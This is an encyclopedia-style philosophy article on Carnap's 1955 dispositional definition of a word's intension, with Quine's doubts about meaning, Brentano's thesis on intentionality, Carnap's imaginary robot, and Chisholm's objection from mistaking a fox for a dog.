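# Dispositional accounts of belief and meaning, and the problem of mistaken identification

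## Why philosophers sought meaning and belief in behaviour

On a dispositional account of belief, to believe something is to be ready to act, speak and react in certain ways. On a dispositional account of meaning, a word's meaning for a speaker depends on which things the speaker is ready to apply it to. Both accounts attracted philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century who wanted psychology and linguistics to rest on what any observer can check. The problem of mistaken identification is an objection to such accounts. A man who mistakes a fox for a dog will call it a dog, although his word "dog" does not cover foxes. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised the objection in 1955 against a definition of meaning that Rudolf Carnap had just published. Carnap was a German-born logician and a leading member of the logical empiricists, who tied the meaning of scientific statements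 to observation.

### Extension and intension

A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and not of others, such as "dog" or "blue". Its extension is the class of actual things it applies to. Its intension is the condition that a thing, actual or merely possible, must meet for the predicate to apply to it. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American logician W. V. Quine (1951) illustrated the difference with the predicates "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". He thought it might be true that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. If so, the two predicates have the same extension. They still differ in intension, because an animal could have a heart and clean its blood with some other organ, even if no such animal exists.

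Carnap had made the distinction exact in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). He used state-descriptions, each of which represents one complete way the world might be by settling, for every elementary sentence of a language, whether that sentence or its negation holds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* reconstructs his account, the intension of a predicate assigns it an extension in every state-description. If P(s) is the class of things to which P applies in state-description s, and a is the state-description that is actually true, then P and Q have the same extension when P(a) = Q(a), and the same intension when P(s) = Q(s) for every s. "Human" and "featherless biped" have the same extension but different intensions, because they apply to the same things in a but not in every state-description.

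People also learn a word's intension and its extension in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* explains that the rules of a language are enough to settle an intension, but an extension also depends on the facts, so only investigation shows whether Walter Scott belongs to the class of human beings. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) wrote that to decide whether a German word denotes a given object, one must know the condition for applying the word and then check whether the object meets it. A speaker's readiness to say "dog" therefore depends on both what she knows about the word and how well she has looked at the animal, but only her knowledge of the word concerns meaning.

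### Quine's demand for behavioural criteria

Carnap and Quine agreed that a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, could be studied scientifically. A linguist can point at things, ask speakers whether the word applies, and record the answers. Quine doubted the notions of meaning, synonymy (sameness of meaning) and analyticity (truth by virtue of meaning alone). He examined the available explanations of these notions and found that each explanation relied on another of the notions.

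"No bachelor is married" counts as analytic because replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns it into a truth of logic, so explaining analyticity this way requires an account of synonymy. Dictionaries don't provide one, since lexicographers only report the synonymies they think usage already contains. Nor is it always enough that two terms can replace each other everywhere without making a true sentence false. In a language sensitive only to extensions, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" meet that condition without being synonymous. Adding "necessarily" to the language makes the test strict enough, but Quine pointed out that this relies on the notion of analyticity, because "necessarily" must be understood as applying only to analytic truths.

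Carnap's artificial languages, with their explicit "semantical rules", did not avoid the circle. Saying that a sentence is true by the semantical rules explains nothing until someone says what makes a rule semantical. Evidence about how people talk might help. Quine wrote that the lexicographer's notion of synonymy still needed clarifying, "presumably in terms relating to linguistic behavior". In a harsher passage of *From a Logical Point of View*, which Carnap later quoted, Quine (1953) wrote that until someone defines synonymy, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about".

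Carnap did not think he strictly had to answer in these terms. He held that a concept defined for a constructed language can prove useful in the further development of such languages, whether or not anything in ordinary speech corresponds to it. But showing this is slow, and Quine doubted whether anything in ordinary speech corresponded to the formal definitions. If Carnap could describe a procedure by which a field linguist tests a claim about what a word means for a speaker, he would answer the doubt directly and justify the formal concepts too. He chose this course because it was simpler, but it made his defence of meaning depend on whether a definition in terms of behaviour would give the right meanings.

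### Dispositions

Speakers have said too little for a word's meaning to be defined by their actual use of it. Nobody has applied "dog" to more than a tiny share of the world's dogs, and hardly anyone has said anything about animals halfway between dog and man. Carnap therefore appealed to what speakers would say.

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. The usual example is solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. If someone burns the lump first, it was still soluble before it burned, even though it never dissolved. Carnap gave a general formula, in which a thing X has the disposition D if it would react to a condition C with a characteristic response R. His own example was a car's capacity for a certain acceleration on a level road at ten miles per hour. The car has that capacity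 even while parked, and an engineer could in principle calculate it from the build of the motor without driving the car. Belief and meaning seem to be like this. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, and "dog" still means for her what it meant when she was awake.

The "would" in these statements is essential. In elementary logic, "if C, then R" is true whenever C is false, so a copper coin that nobody ever wets would count as soluble. A disposition has to involve a contrary-to-fact conditional, a statement of what would happen in circumstances that may never occur. Quine listed such conditionals among the "debatable devices" of scientific language. A reader who shared all his doubts could complain that Carnap was explaining one suspect notion with another. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to solubility, and Chisholm's objection does not depend on it.

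### Belief as a disposition

Philosophers had been treating states of mind in a similar way for about twenty years. Carnap reported in *Testability and Meaning* that empiricists agreed that the meaning of a sentence is more or less closely related to how one might verify it. Since nobody can look into another person's mind, this view encouraged them to connect psychological sentences with bodies and behaviour. In 1932 Carnap held that "Mr A is excited" translates into a statement about A's body and its responses: a fast pulse and rapid breathing, vehement answers to questions, and violent movements under certain stimuli.

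Scholars dispute how far this made Carnap a behaviourist. Ambrus (2023), in *Carnap fizikalista hit-elméletei* ("Carnap's physicalist theories of belief"), argues against the standard behaviourist reading, which he finds in Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, among others. On his reading, Carnap claimed in 1932 that the psychological sentence and the bodily one are true in the same cases, but not that they have the same intension. By 1938, Carnap was describing an angry creature's movements as symptoms of its anger, and the anger can be present without them.

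The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle is the more usual example of a behaviourist about the mind, because of *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On the common reading, which Ambrus reports, Ryle held that to have a belief is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways in certain situations, and that analysing everyday talk about the mind reveals this connection. In 1951 the logical empiricist Herbert Feigl called Ryle's proposals out of date, saying that Carnap and others had held much the same view two decades earlier and had since given it up.

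R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, tied belief to successful action. In "Belief and Action" (1946), quoted in Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957), he suggested that a man believes a proposition p if, on occasions relevant to p, he does things that will tend to satisfy his "springs of action" if p is true but not if p is false. For example, a commuter who wants to get to work and believes that the 8:15 is running walks to the station. The walk helps him get to work if the train is running, but not if it isn't.

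Chisholm answered with the example of people who have gone over Niagara Falls. Some of them wanted to survive and believed, correctly, that the water at the bottom is deep, but going over the falls was unlikely to keep them alive. According to the definition, their action should have tended to satisfy their wish, because their belief was true. But whether an action serves a want depends on much more than the truth of one belief. Chisholm added that "wish" and "spring of action" are themselves psychological terms, so anyone who wants to explain belief wholly in terms of behaviour has to explain them too.

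Carnap's own analysis, in *Meaning and Necessity*, replaced action in general with one kind of response, assent to a sentence. As Ambrus sets it out, "John believes that D" is true if some sentence S, in some language, meets two conditions:

- S is intensionally isomorphic to "D", which means that the two sentences have the same structure and the same intension, both as wholes and part by part;
- John is disposed to respond affirmatively to S as a sentence of that language.

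The definition includes the condition on structure because sameness of intension between whole sentences is too weak for belief. Logically equivalent sentences have the same intension, but John may accept one and reject the other because he cannot follow the proof that connects them. Carnap's example was a pair of formulas that Bertrand Russell had proved equivalent. The definition allows a sentence of any language, so John need not know English. He does have to respond to S as a sentence of its language, so saying "ja" to German sentences he does not understand would not give him a belief.

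The analysis was attractive because an observer can record an affirmative response. Ambrus thinks that Carnap meant the response as a way of identifying an inner state, whereas Fodor read him as equating belief with a willingness to utter a sentence. The difference matters less for a definition than one might expect, because on either reading the formula has to be true exactly when John believes that D. The formula also refers to sentences with the same intension, so it explains belief only to someone who already has an account of intension.

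### Brentano's thesis

Chisholm doubted that any programme of this sort could succeed, for a reason that went back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. Brentano held that psychological phenomena are directed upon an object, which need not exist, and that nothing merely physical is like this. Chisholm explained the idea with Diogenes, the ancient Greek philosopher who is supposed to have lived in a tub and searched for an honest man. The statements that Diogenes looked for an honest man and that he sat in his tub are grammatically alike, since each seems to relate him to something. But the first could be true even if there had never been an honest man, while the second could not be true without a tub.

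An intentional term is one, such as "looks for", "believes" or "refers to", that can hold of a person and an object even if the object does not exist. It is spelled with a "t", unlike "intensional", the adjective from "intension". Chisholm gave three tests for sentences that contain such terms. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" is intentional because neither it nor its denial implies that there are honest men, or that there are none. A sentence that contains a clause, such as "James believes there are tigers in India", is intentional if neither it nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. A sentence is also intentional if replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was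 in command, although Eisenhower was that man.

Statements about what is necessary can also pass these tests, and Ambrus notes the common criticism that Chisholm conflated the intentional with the intensional. When astronomers counted nine planets, "nine" and "the number of the planets" named the same number, yet it is necessary that nine is greater than seven and not necessary that the planets number more than seven. A sentence can therefore pass without being about anyone's mind, so the tests fail as a definition of the mental. The challenge remains, because it is to describe belief without using any intentional term.

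Chisholm restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. He held that we don't need intentional sentences to describe the physical world. Someone may say that a cash register "knows that 7 and 5 are 12", but they could say instead that if you press the two keys, the machine will produce a slip marked "12". To describe believing, wanting or perceiving, however, we must use either intentional sentences or terms that we wouldn't need for anything physical. Chisholm added the clause about special terms because someone could otherwise avoid intentional sentences by inventing new terms. They could say of a man who takes something for a deer that "his perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". That sentence is not intentional, but nobody would need the term "deer-inclusive" to describe a rock or a motor.

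### What depended on a definition of meaning

To prove Brentano wrong, someone had to define belief in the vocabulary we use for sugar and cars. The most promising way was through language. A. J. Ayer, the best-known British logical empiricist, had suggested in his inaugural lecture, *Thinking and Meaning*, that a man believes there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences containing words that designate unicorns. Chisholm replied that "designates" is also an intentional term, since "In German, *Einhorn* designates unicorns" implies neither that there are unicorns nor that there are none. *Einhorn* designates unicorns only because people use it to do so, not because of any physical property of the noise or the ink marks. Carnap's 1947 analysis had the same problem because it relied on sameness of intension.

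With a behavioural definition of intension, philosophers could have explained belief entirely in terms of behaviour. Belief could be defined as a disposition to accept sentences with certain meanings, those meanings could be defined by the intensions of words, and the intensions by the responses speakers give when shown things. No intentional term would remain, and Brentano's thesis would be false. But if the definition of intension has to mention what the speaker believes, the explanation is circular, because it explains belief by meaning and meaning by belief.

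In 1955 Carnap defined the intension of a word for a speaker as the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. He was replying to Quine, in a paper that does not mention Brentano. Chisholm saw that Carnap's definition, if adequate, might also yield a definition of "believe" with nothing intentional in it.

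## Carnap's definition of 1955 and how it was to be tested

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap imagined a linguist who knows no German and sets out to learn it by observing one speaker, Karl. Carnap kept to words for observable things, such as "blau" (blue) and "Hund" (dog). Someone who knows German goes from the condition for applying "Hund" to the things that meet it, but the linguist has to find out which things Karl calls "Hund" and then work back to the condition.

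### Karl's three classes

The linguist points at things, or waits for Karl to mention them, and records whether Karl is willing to apply "Hund" to each one. Within the region he surveys, his records divide things into three classes:

- things to which Karl is willing to apply "Hund", which make up the word's extension for Karl in that region;
- things of which Karl denies it;
- things of which Karl will neither affirm nor deny it.

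The more things Karl leaves open, the vaguer his word is. Carnap added that this measure ignores the effect of Karl's ignorance. Karl may hesitate over a shape at dusk because he can't see it properly, but that doesn't make "Hund" vague. For "Mensch" (human being), Karl leaves very few things open.

The linguist can guess from this sample how Karl would respond to things elsewhere. He can even propose a hypothesis about the word's extension in the whole universe. Nobody could verify this hypothesis completely, but any single instance of it can be tested. The linguist may go wrong because he generalizes wrongly from his sample, or because he accepts a response that rests on a misunderstanding or on a factual error of Karl's. Carnap set these difficulties aside for the rest of the paper. His opponents, Quine and Morton White, accepted the study of extension in spite of them, and said that their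 objection to intension was one of principle. So Carnap assumed that a linguist can find a word's extension, and asked how the linguist can then determine its intension.

### "Horse" or "horse or unicorn"

Two linguists can agree on exactly which objects in the world Karl's word "Pferd" applies to and still disagree about what the word means, because many properties, perhaps infinitely many, belong to exactly those objects. For example, one linguist writes "Pferd: horse" in his dictionary and the other writes "Pferd: horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both entries fit everything Karl could say about an actual thing.

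Carnap described two views of this disagreement. On the extensionalist thesis, which he thought Quine held, the linguist may choose any property that fits the extension. He may prefer a simple one, but no choice is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the thesis that there is no fact of the matter about translation beyond matters of extension. On the intensionalist thesis, which Carnap defended, each dictionary entry is an empirical hypothesis that the linguist can test by observing how Karl speaks.

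Carnap argued that the linguist can ask Karl about unicorns. The question could include a German word for "possible". Carnap did not object in principle to such words, but he found them ambiguous and thought the linguist could do without them. The linguist can describe a thing similar to a horse but with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, and leave open whether any such thing exists. He can point at a real horse and describe the change, or show Karl a picture. If Karl is willing to call such a thing a "Pferd", his answer supports the entry "horse or unicorn", and if he refuses, it supports "horse". The two entries therefore lead to different predictions about what Karl will say, although they apply to the same actual animals.

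Another of Carnap's examples is harder for an extensionalist to explain. German dictionaries translate "Einhorn" as "unicorn" and "Kobold" as "goblin". Suppose someone swaps the two translations. There are no unicorns or goblins, so all four words have the same extension, the empty class, and the swapped entries fit as well as the usual ones. With "Pferd", an extensionalist can say that "horse" is simpler than "horse or unicorn". Here the swapped entries are as simple as the usual ones, so he has to attribute the preference for the usual ones to a tradition among lexicographers. To set that tradition aside, Carnap asked whether a man who had learned both languages by using them, without lessons or dictionaries, would accept the swapped translation. He clearly expected that the man would not.

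An extensionalist might reply that ordinary people refuse to talk about things that don't exist. If Karl were like that, Carnap wrote, the linguist could lie to him and report having seen unicorns. But Carnap saw no need for the lie, because people often talk about plans they may not carry out, reports that may be false, dreams and fairy tales. He thought one could write a manual for testing hypotheses about intension, with rules much like those psychologists and anthropologists already used.

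After writing the paper, Carnap came across a 1953 book by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess that had partly done this. It contained questionnaires on sameness of meaning, with statistical results. Naess gave people pairs of sentences, whereas Carnap's linguist shows Karl objects. Some of Naess's questions were about possible cases, such as whether the person could imagine circumstances in which he would accept one sentence and reject the other. Carnap counted the book as abundant evidence for the intensionalist thesis. It at least suggests that people can answer such questions.

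### Which cases the linguist must ask about

To find a word's intension, the linguist starts from a few things to which Karl applies the word and asks how far their size, shape and colour can change before Karl stops applying it. The kinds of thing to which the word still applies make up its range, and Carnap was content to define the intension as this range.

Every logically possible case counts, meaning every kind of thing that can be described without contradiction, including kinds that the laws of nature exclude or that Karl merely believes they exclude. If Karl believes that by a law of nature every P is Q, the linguist must still get him to consider a P that is not Q. Suppose Karl believes that no horse could be green. The linguist asks him to imagine an animal just like a horse except that it is green, and Karl says that he would call it a "Pferd". This shows that Karl's belief that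 horses are not green is not part of what he means by the word. A list of the actual things that Karl calls "Pferd" could not have distinguished this belief from the word's meaning, since none of them is green.

Asking about possible cases also brings out a new kind of vagueness, which Carnap called intensional vagueness. Karl can say of almost any animal now alive whether he would call it a "Mensch". If the linguist asks about the ancestors of human beings, Karl will find it hard to draw a line, but the range of doubtful cases is still fairly small. The linguist then describes creatures halfway between a man and a dog, a man and a lion, or a man and a hawk. It doesn't matter whether such creatures exist or ever have. Karl has probably never thought about them, unless he studies mythology or reads science fiction, so he will leave many of these cases undecided. Carnap concluded that Karl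 does not completely understand his own word. This follows from making the intension cover every possible case, though it is an odd thing to say of a competent speaker of German. Carnap added that the gap hardly bothers Karl, because it has little practical importance.

Scientists have more reason to close such gaps. The oldest chemistry books listed many properties of water or sulphuric acid without indicating which ones a substance must have to be either. From the book alone, a reader can't tell which statements were true by definition for its author. Later chemists defined compounds by their molecular formula, such as H₂O. They defined elements first by atomic weight, then by place in Mendeleev's table, and finally, once they distinguished isotopes, by the numbers of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. Carnap expected this trend towards explicit rules to continue. He argued that scientists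 need rules for intensions as well as extensions, because intensional vagueness would otherwise make it harder for them to understand one another.

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka (1973), in *Carnap's Semantics in Retrospect*, objected that Carnap's linguist should ask how Karl would respond to possible worlds, meaning whole situations in which Karl might find himself, rather than to possible things. For example, a flea of a given size is a big flea if the other fleas are smaller and not a big flea if they are larger, so a description of the flea alone does not settle whether "big flea" applies to it. Hintikka also complained that Carnap relied on the dubious notion of a possible individual. This seems unfair, because Carnap wrote in an endnote that he preferred to apply "possible" only to kinds and other intensions, and that a possible case is a kind of object that might have members.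 The flea example still shows that Carnap's method needs fuller descriptions for words like "big", but Carnap confined his paper to words for the observable properties of bodies, and the example doesn't show that the method fails for "Pferd".

### The definition

Carnap took these tests to show that any claim about a predicate's intension for a speaker has a clear empirical sense, and he then gave a general definition. The intension of a predicate Q for a speaker X is "the general condition which ..." for X to be willing to ascribe Q to it. He called this a rough characterisation. Strictly, it should also mention a time, because people change the way they use words.

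He made the definition more explicit by using dispositions. To be able to use a language, on his account, is to have a system of interconnected dispositions to make certain linguistic responses. Q has the property F as its intension for X if the dispositions that make up X's language include this one:

X ascribes Q to any object y if and only if y has F.

Both halves of "if and only if" are needed. If Karl applied "Pferd" to every horse but also to cows, being a horse would be sufficient for him to apply the word but not necessary. If he applied it only to horses but refused it to white ones, being a horse would be necessary but not sufficient. In neither case would being a horse be the intension of his word. Karl only has to respond in the right pattern. The linguist has to find the property F that fits the pattern, and Karl need not be able to say what it is.

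Carnap required F to be an observable property, meaning one that people can either observe directly or define explicitly in terms of directly observable properties. "Blue" and "horse" satisfy this requirement more easily than "magnetic" or "honest".

The formula assumes that X has an answer for every object. To allow for vagueness, Carnap replaced F with a pair of properties, F₁ and F₂:

- X affirms Q of y if and only if y has F₁;
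- X denies Q of y if and only if y has F₂.

If y has neither property, X gives neither answer. The property of having neither F₁ nor F₂ is the word's zone of vagueness, which may be empty. For Karl's "Mensch", the people he meets have F₁, dogs and hawks have F₂, and a creature halfway between a man and a hawk probably has neither. The two properties must be mutually exclusive, or Karl would both apply the word to the same thing and deny that it applies.

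In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Chalmers (2011) restates the account in a form that connects it with the state-descriptions of *Meaning and Necessity*. He treats the intension as a function that takes each possible case to the extension the speaker would pick out in it. Each question to Karl then reveals one value of the function. No linguist can ask about every case, but Karl's dispositions to answer in the remaining cases fix the other values.

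### Synonymy and analyticity

Carnap thought that one could characterise the intensions of other expressions, including whole sentences, in a similar way. He could then define the notions that Quine had found obscure, although he did so in a simple form and did not claim to be exact:

- within a language L, two expressions are synonymous for X at a time t when X's dispositions at that time give both of them one and the same intension;
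- a sentence of L is analytic for X at t when the intension it then has for X takes in every possible case.

"Ross" is a more elevated German word for a horse than "Pferd". If Karl would apply both words in the same possible cases, they are synonyms for him, even if only "Ross" makes him think of knights. Carnap used "intension" only for the part of meaning relevant to truth, and left out emphasis and emotional associations. If the words are vague, it seems that both F₁ and F₂ should match, since Karl might affirm two words of the same things but deny one more readily than the other. Carnap's definition covers only one speaker and one language, but it is easy to extend to two of each. The linguist needs this to check a German–English dictionary, because he has to compare Karl's intension for a German word with an English speaker's intension for an English one.

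Carnap identified the intension of a sentence with its truth-condition, the range of possible cases in which it is true. One example is the German for "No Pferd has a single horn in the middle of its forehead". If the correct entry for Karl's word "Pferd" is "horse", and he would not apply the word to anything with such a horn, then no possible case makes the sentence false, and it is analytic for him. If the correct entry is "horse or unicorn", a possible case containing a unicorn makes the sentence false. The sentence is then not analytic for him, though it is still true because there happen to be no unicorns. Karl's answer to the question about the unicorn is therefore the kind of evidence Quine had asked for, because it also settles whether the sentence is true by meaning alone.

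Because the definitions mention a time, they also give a test for change of meaning, which Chalmers uses against another of Quine's arguments. Quine held that people can keep treating any statement as true, whatever happens, if they adjust enough of their other beliefs. In Chalmers's example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. He then hears of a tidy unmarried man of 25, and replies that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. On Carnap's account, whether Fred has changed what he means by "bachelor" depends on what he would have said if someone had described such a man to him before he knew that one existed. If he would already have refused to call the man a bachelor, he has always used the word in an unusual way. If he would have called him one, he has since changed the word's meaning. Being unmarried is not an observable property in Carnap's sense, so the example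 applies the method to a word of a kind Carnap did not design it for.

Heck argues in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority* that dispositions alone can't determine which sentences are analytic. Suppose you learned that most people, and the dictionaries too, use "bachelor" for a man who is not in a sexually exclusive relationship, married or not. It would be rational for you to stop accepting "All bachelors are unmarried". You are already disposed to reject the sentence if you learn such a thing, so there is a possible case in which you would reject it, and on this account it isn't analytic for you. Heck aims the argument at Chalmers's version. Carnap has a partial defence, because his questions are about what an object is like, and the habits of lexicographers are not a feature of the man being described. But he gave no general rule for excluding such information from the cases.

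### Two ways to find a disposition

Carnap named two ways to find out whether X is disposed to give a response R under a condition C. In the behaviouristic method, an investigator produces C and watches whether R occurs. In structure analysis, the investigator examines the present state of X in enough detail to calculate, using general laws, how X would respond to C. In Carnap's example, one can test a car's acceleration by driving it and watching, or by studying the motor and calculating.

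Linguists who question people are using the behaviouristic method. Structure analysis of Karl would require investigating his body in great detail, above all his central nervous system. Carnap admitted that the physiology of his day made this impracticable, but he thought it possible in theory.

Quine (1960) later took a similar view in *Word and Object*, presuming that a disposition to assent to a sentence is some subtle structural condition of the speaker, comparable to solubility or an allergy. But speakers can share a disposition without sharing a structure. Hintikka pointed out that computer scientists can say that a machine has information in its memory without specifying the kind of memory. Similarly, a word could have the same intension for two speakers whose internal structures differ, and structure analysis would then require a separate calculation for each.

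### The robot

To show structure analysis at work on language, Carnap replaced Karl with a robot whose blueprint the investigator has. The robot can observe things and use a language. It has one output organ and three inputs:

- A is an organ of sight, in front of which the investigator places an object;
- B receives a description of a kind of object, in writing or as holes in a card;
- C receives a predicate.

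The investigator always uses C, together with either A or B but not both. When an object is presented at A, the question is whether the predicate at C applies to it. When a description is entered at B, the question is whether the predicate applies to any object that fits the description. The robot affirms, denies or abstains. It abstains, for example, if it has not observed enough or if the description leaves the matter open. Given "four-legged animal" at B and "horse" at C, it should abstain even if its word "horse" is perfectly precise, because some four-legged animals are horses and others are not.

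An investigator who uses the behaviouristic method proceeds much as the linguist does with Karl. He begins by placing objects at A. Once he has tentatively interpreted some words, he uses them in descriptions at B, leaving out the word he is testing at C. Heck asks in what language the investigator is to give these descriptions, and the procedure partly answers the question, since the investigator uses words he has already interpreted by means of objects. But the interpretation of those first words needs its own support. Chalmers notes that Carnap in effect assumes fixed meanings for the basic vocabulary, and sees one of Quine's later arguments as partly a response to Carnap on this point. Quine argued that incompatible manuals of translation can all fit the whole of a speaker's dispositions to speech. If he was right, even a complete record of the robot's responses would not settle how to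 interpret those first words.

With the blueprint, the investigator can calculate the robot's responses without waiting for them. From the blueprint and the laws of physics governing the robot's organs, he may be able to derive a result of this form: when Q is at C, the robot affirms if and only if an object with F₁ is at A, and denies if and only if an object with F₂ is at A. The boundary of Q's intension then lies between the boundaries of F₁ and F₂. For colour words, the gap may be quite small if the investigator has enough colour samples.

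Such calculations give the investigator a small vocabulary V of interpreted words. He then turns to input B and considers every description D he can build from V. He may be able to derive that when P is at C, the robot affirms if and only if D logically implies a certain property G₁, and denies if and only if D logically implies another property G₂. The boundary of P's intension then lies between those of G₁ and G₂. By repeating this, he can extend his results to more of the robot's language, and eventually to all of it. Carnap considered structure analysis the more powerful method because it can yield a general, and sometimes complete, answer about a word, whereas an investigator who watches responses learns only about the objects and descriptions he has tried.

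The investigator can also calculate how the robot would respond if an object that does not exist, such as a unicorn, were presented at A. The calculation is about the robot's workings, so it does not depend on whether unicorns exist.

The investigator cannot, however, calculate how the robot would respond to a body of liquid iron at 60 °F (about 16 °C) in front of A. It is a law of physics that iron is solid at this temperature, and he needs this law to calculate how the robot works, because some of its cogwheels are made of iron and he has to know that they won't melt. If he adds the premise that there is such a body in front of A, his premises contradict each other. Every statement follows logically from a contradiction, so he can derive both that the robot would affirm and that it would deny.

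If the investigator instead enters the description "liquid iron body with the temperature of 60 °F" at B, the difficulty disappears. His premise is now about a card with certain holes in it, which no law of physics rules out, so he can keep the law about iron and calculate what the robot will do with the card. The card in effect gives the robot the premise that y is a liquid iron body at 60 °F, and the robot tries to derive either "y is R" or "y is not R", where R is the predicate at C. If the calculation shows that the robot would derive "y is R" and affirm, then liquid iron at 60 °F falls within the intension of R, although no such thing can exist. The investigator can therefore use input B to test causally impossible kinds of object, whereas he can use A only for kinds whose existence would not conflict with the laws he needs.

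This works only because Carnap supposed that the robot reasons from the premise on the card alone. If it also used the law that iron is solid at 60 °F, it would reach a contradiction. Similarly, the linguist asks Karl to set aside a supposed law of nature and say what he would call a green horse.

Carnap wrote in an endnote that since the concept of intension applies even to a robot, it does not have the psychological character of the traditional concept of meaning. His robot was imaginary, but *Carnap's Robot Redux*, by Allen, puts a large language model in its role. The example also bears on Brentano's thesis. A critic could fairly ask what "willing to ascribe" means, since it sounds like a description of a state of mind. For the robot, it means only that the output organ gives the affirmative response when a certain predicate is at C and a certain object is at A. An engineer could describe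 this in the same terms as a cash register. If the same kind of description fits Karl, with his nervous system in place of the blueprint, then an observer can say what Karl's words mean without using any intentional terms.

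## Chisholm's objection: the fox taken for a dog

On Carnap's definition, Karl's word "Hund" covers whatever Karl is willing to call a "Hund". But people sometimes call a thing by the wrong name because they misidentify it. Chisholm raised this objection within the year in a three-page paper, "A Note on Carnap's Meaning Analysis". It appeared in the December 1955 issue of *Philosophical Studies* (volume 6, issue 6), the journal that had published Carnap's paper, with Carnap's reply directly after it. Chisholm repeated the argument in *Perceiving*, where he asked whether anyone could refute Brentano by explaining belief through language.

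### The argument

Carnap had not explained what it is to "ascribe" a predicate to a thing, so Chisholm proposed that Karl ascribes "Hund" to an animal if, in its presence, he answers yes to the question "Hund?". Chisholm assumed for the sake of argument that words like "willing" and "question" present no difficulty, although they may already presuppose something about what Karl thinks or intends. His objection therefore applies equally to Carnap's robot, whose willingness consists only in what its output organ does.

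He also laid down a test for the definition. Karl speaks ordinary German, so an object should fulfil the intension of "Hund" for him if and only if it is a dog. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Karl is in the presence of a fox and takes it to be a dog.
2. If someone asks him "Hund?", he is therefore willing to answer yes.
3. On Carnap's definition, the intension of "Hund" for Karl is the condition an object must fulfil for him to be willing to ascribe the word to it.
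4. Karl is willing to ascribe the word to the fox, so the fox fulfils that condition.
5. The fox therefore fulfils the intension of "Hund" for Karl.
6. But "Hund" means dog in Karl's German, and a fox is not a dog, so the definition gives the wrong meaning.

The conclusion about the fox follows from the word "must". If a thing must meet some condition before Karl will call it a "Hund", and he calls the fox a "Hund", then the fox meets that condition. So the condition can't be that the thing is a dog. Carnap's more explicit formula leads to the same result. If the property F in it is being a dog, Karl has ascribed the word to something that lacks F. Karl also produces a counterexample if he takes a distant dog for a sheep and answers no, because he has then refused the word to something that has F. Carnap's allowance for vagueness doesn't help, because Karl is not in doubt about either animal.

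The definition concerns Karl's dispositions, so the objection applies even if he has never made such a mistake. It is enough that he would call a fox a "Hund" if he saw one in bad light, as most people who use the word probably would.

A defender of Carnap could accept the conclusion and hold that "Hund", as Karl uses it, does cover some foxes. But then Karl could never be wrong when he sincerely applies the word, because if its intension is whatever condition makes him willing to apply it, everything he is willing to apply it to meets that condition. He did not mistake the fox for a dog, because in his sense of the word it was a "Hund". Yet when the animal comes closer, Karl will say that it wasn't a dog after all. On this view he has no mistake to correct, unless the meaning of his word changed as the fox approached.

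### Ten encounters

An invented example shows how the definition goes wrong. A linguist joins Karl on his walks and asks him "Hund?" about ten animals. Karl says yes to six dogs seen close up and to one fox at dusk, which he takes for a dog. He says no to two foxes seen by day and to one distant dog, which he takes for a sheep. The linguist then checks three conditions against the answers.

| What Karl met | His answer | "is a dog" | "is a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk" | "Karl believes it to be a dog" |
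| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| six dogs, close up | yes | fits | fits | fits |
| one fox, at dusk | yes | does not fit | fits | fits |
| two foxes, by day | no | fits | fits | fits |
| one dog, far off | no | does not fit | fits | fits |
| Answers that fit | | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The right meaning, being a dog, fits only eight of the ten answers, while the contrived condition about dusk and distance fits all of them. Carnap's "if and only if" allows no exceptions.

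Carnap could object that F is supposed to be an observable property of the animal itself, and being seen at dusk is not one. The restriction is reasonable, but the definition still fails. Suppose the fox Karl saw at dusk was one of the two he had seen by day. He has then said both yes and no to the same animal, so no property that the animal keeps all day can fit both answers. With the restriction, no property satisfies the formula and "Hund" has no intension for Karl, while without it the word has the wrong intension.

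### More often than not

Chisholm considered whether the definition could use the fact that Karl is usually right about dogs. The intension of "Hund" would then be the condition that an object must fulfil "more often than not" for Karl to be willing to ascribe the word to it. This gives the right result for the ten encounters, because Karl said yes to six of the seven dogs and only one of the three foxes.

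The result depends, however, on which animals Karl happened to meet. Without the two foxes that he saw by day, eight encounters remain. "Dog" fits six of those answers, and "dog or fox" fits seven. A linguist who chose the meaning that fits the most answers would have to write "dog or fox" in his dictionary, although Karl's German has not changed.

Chisholm's own two examples are of this kind. Suppose Karl learned the word "Fuchs" (fox) from picture books, and the only fox he has ever met is the one he took for a dog. He would have answered no to "Fuchs?" on that occasion, so by the amended definition the fox does not fulfil the intension of his word "Fuchs". Suppose also that Karl believes in unicorns, and that the one time he thinks he sees one, the animal is really a horse. He has applied "Einhorn" (unicorn) only to a horse, so the horse fulfils the intension of "Einhorn". Karl will never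 meet enough unicorns to outweigh this mistake, because there are none.

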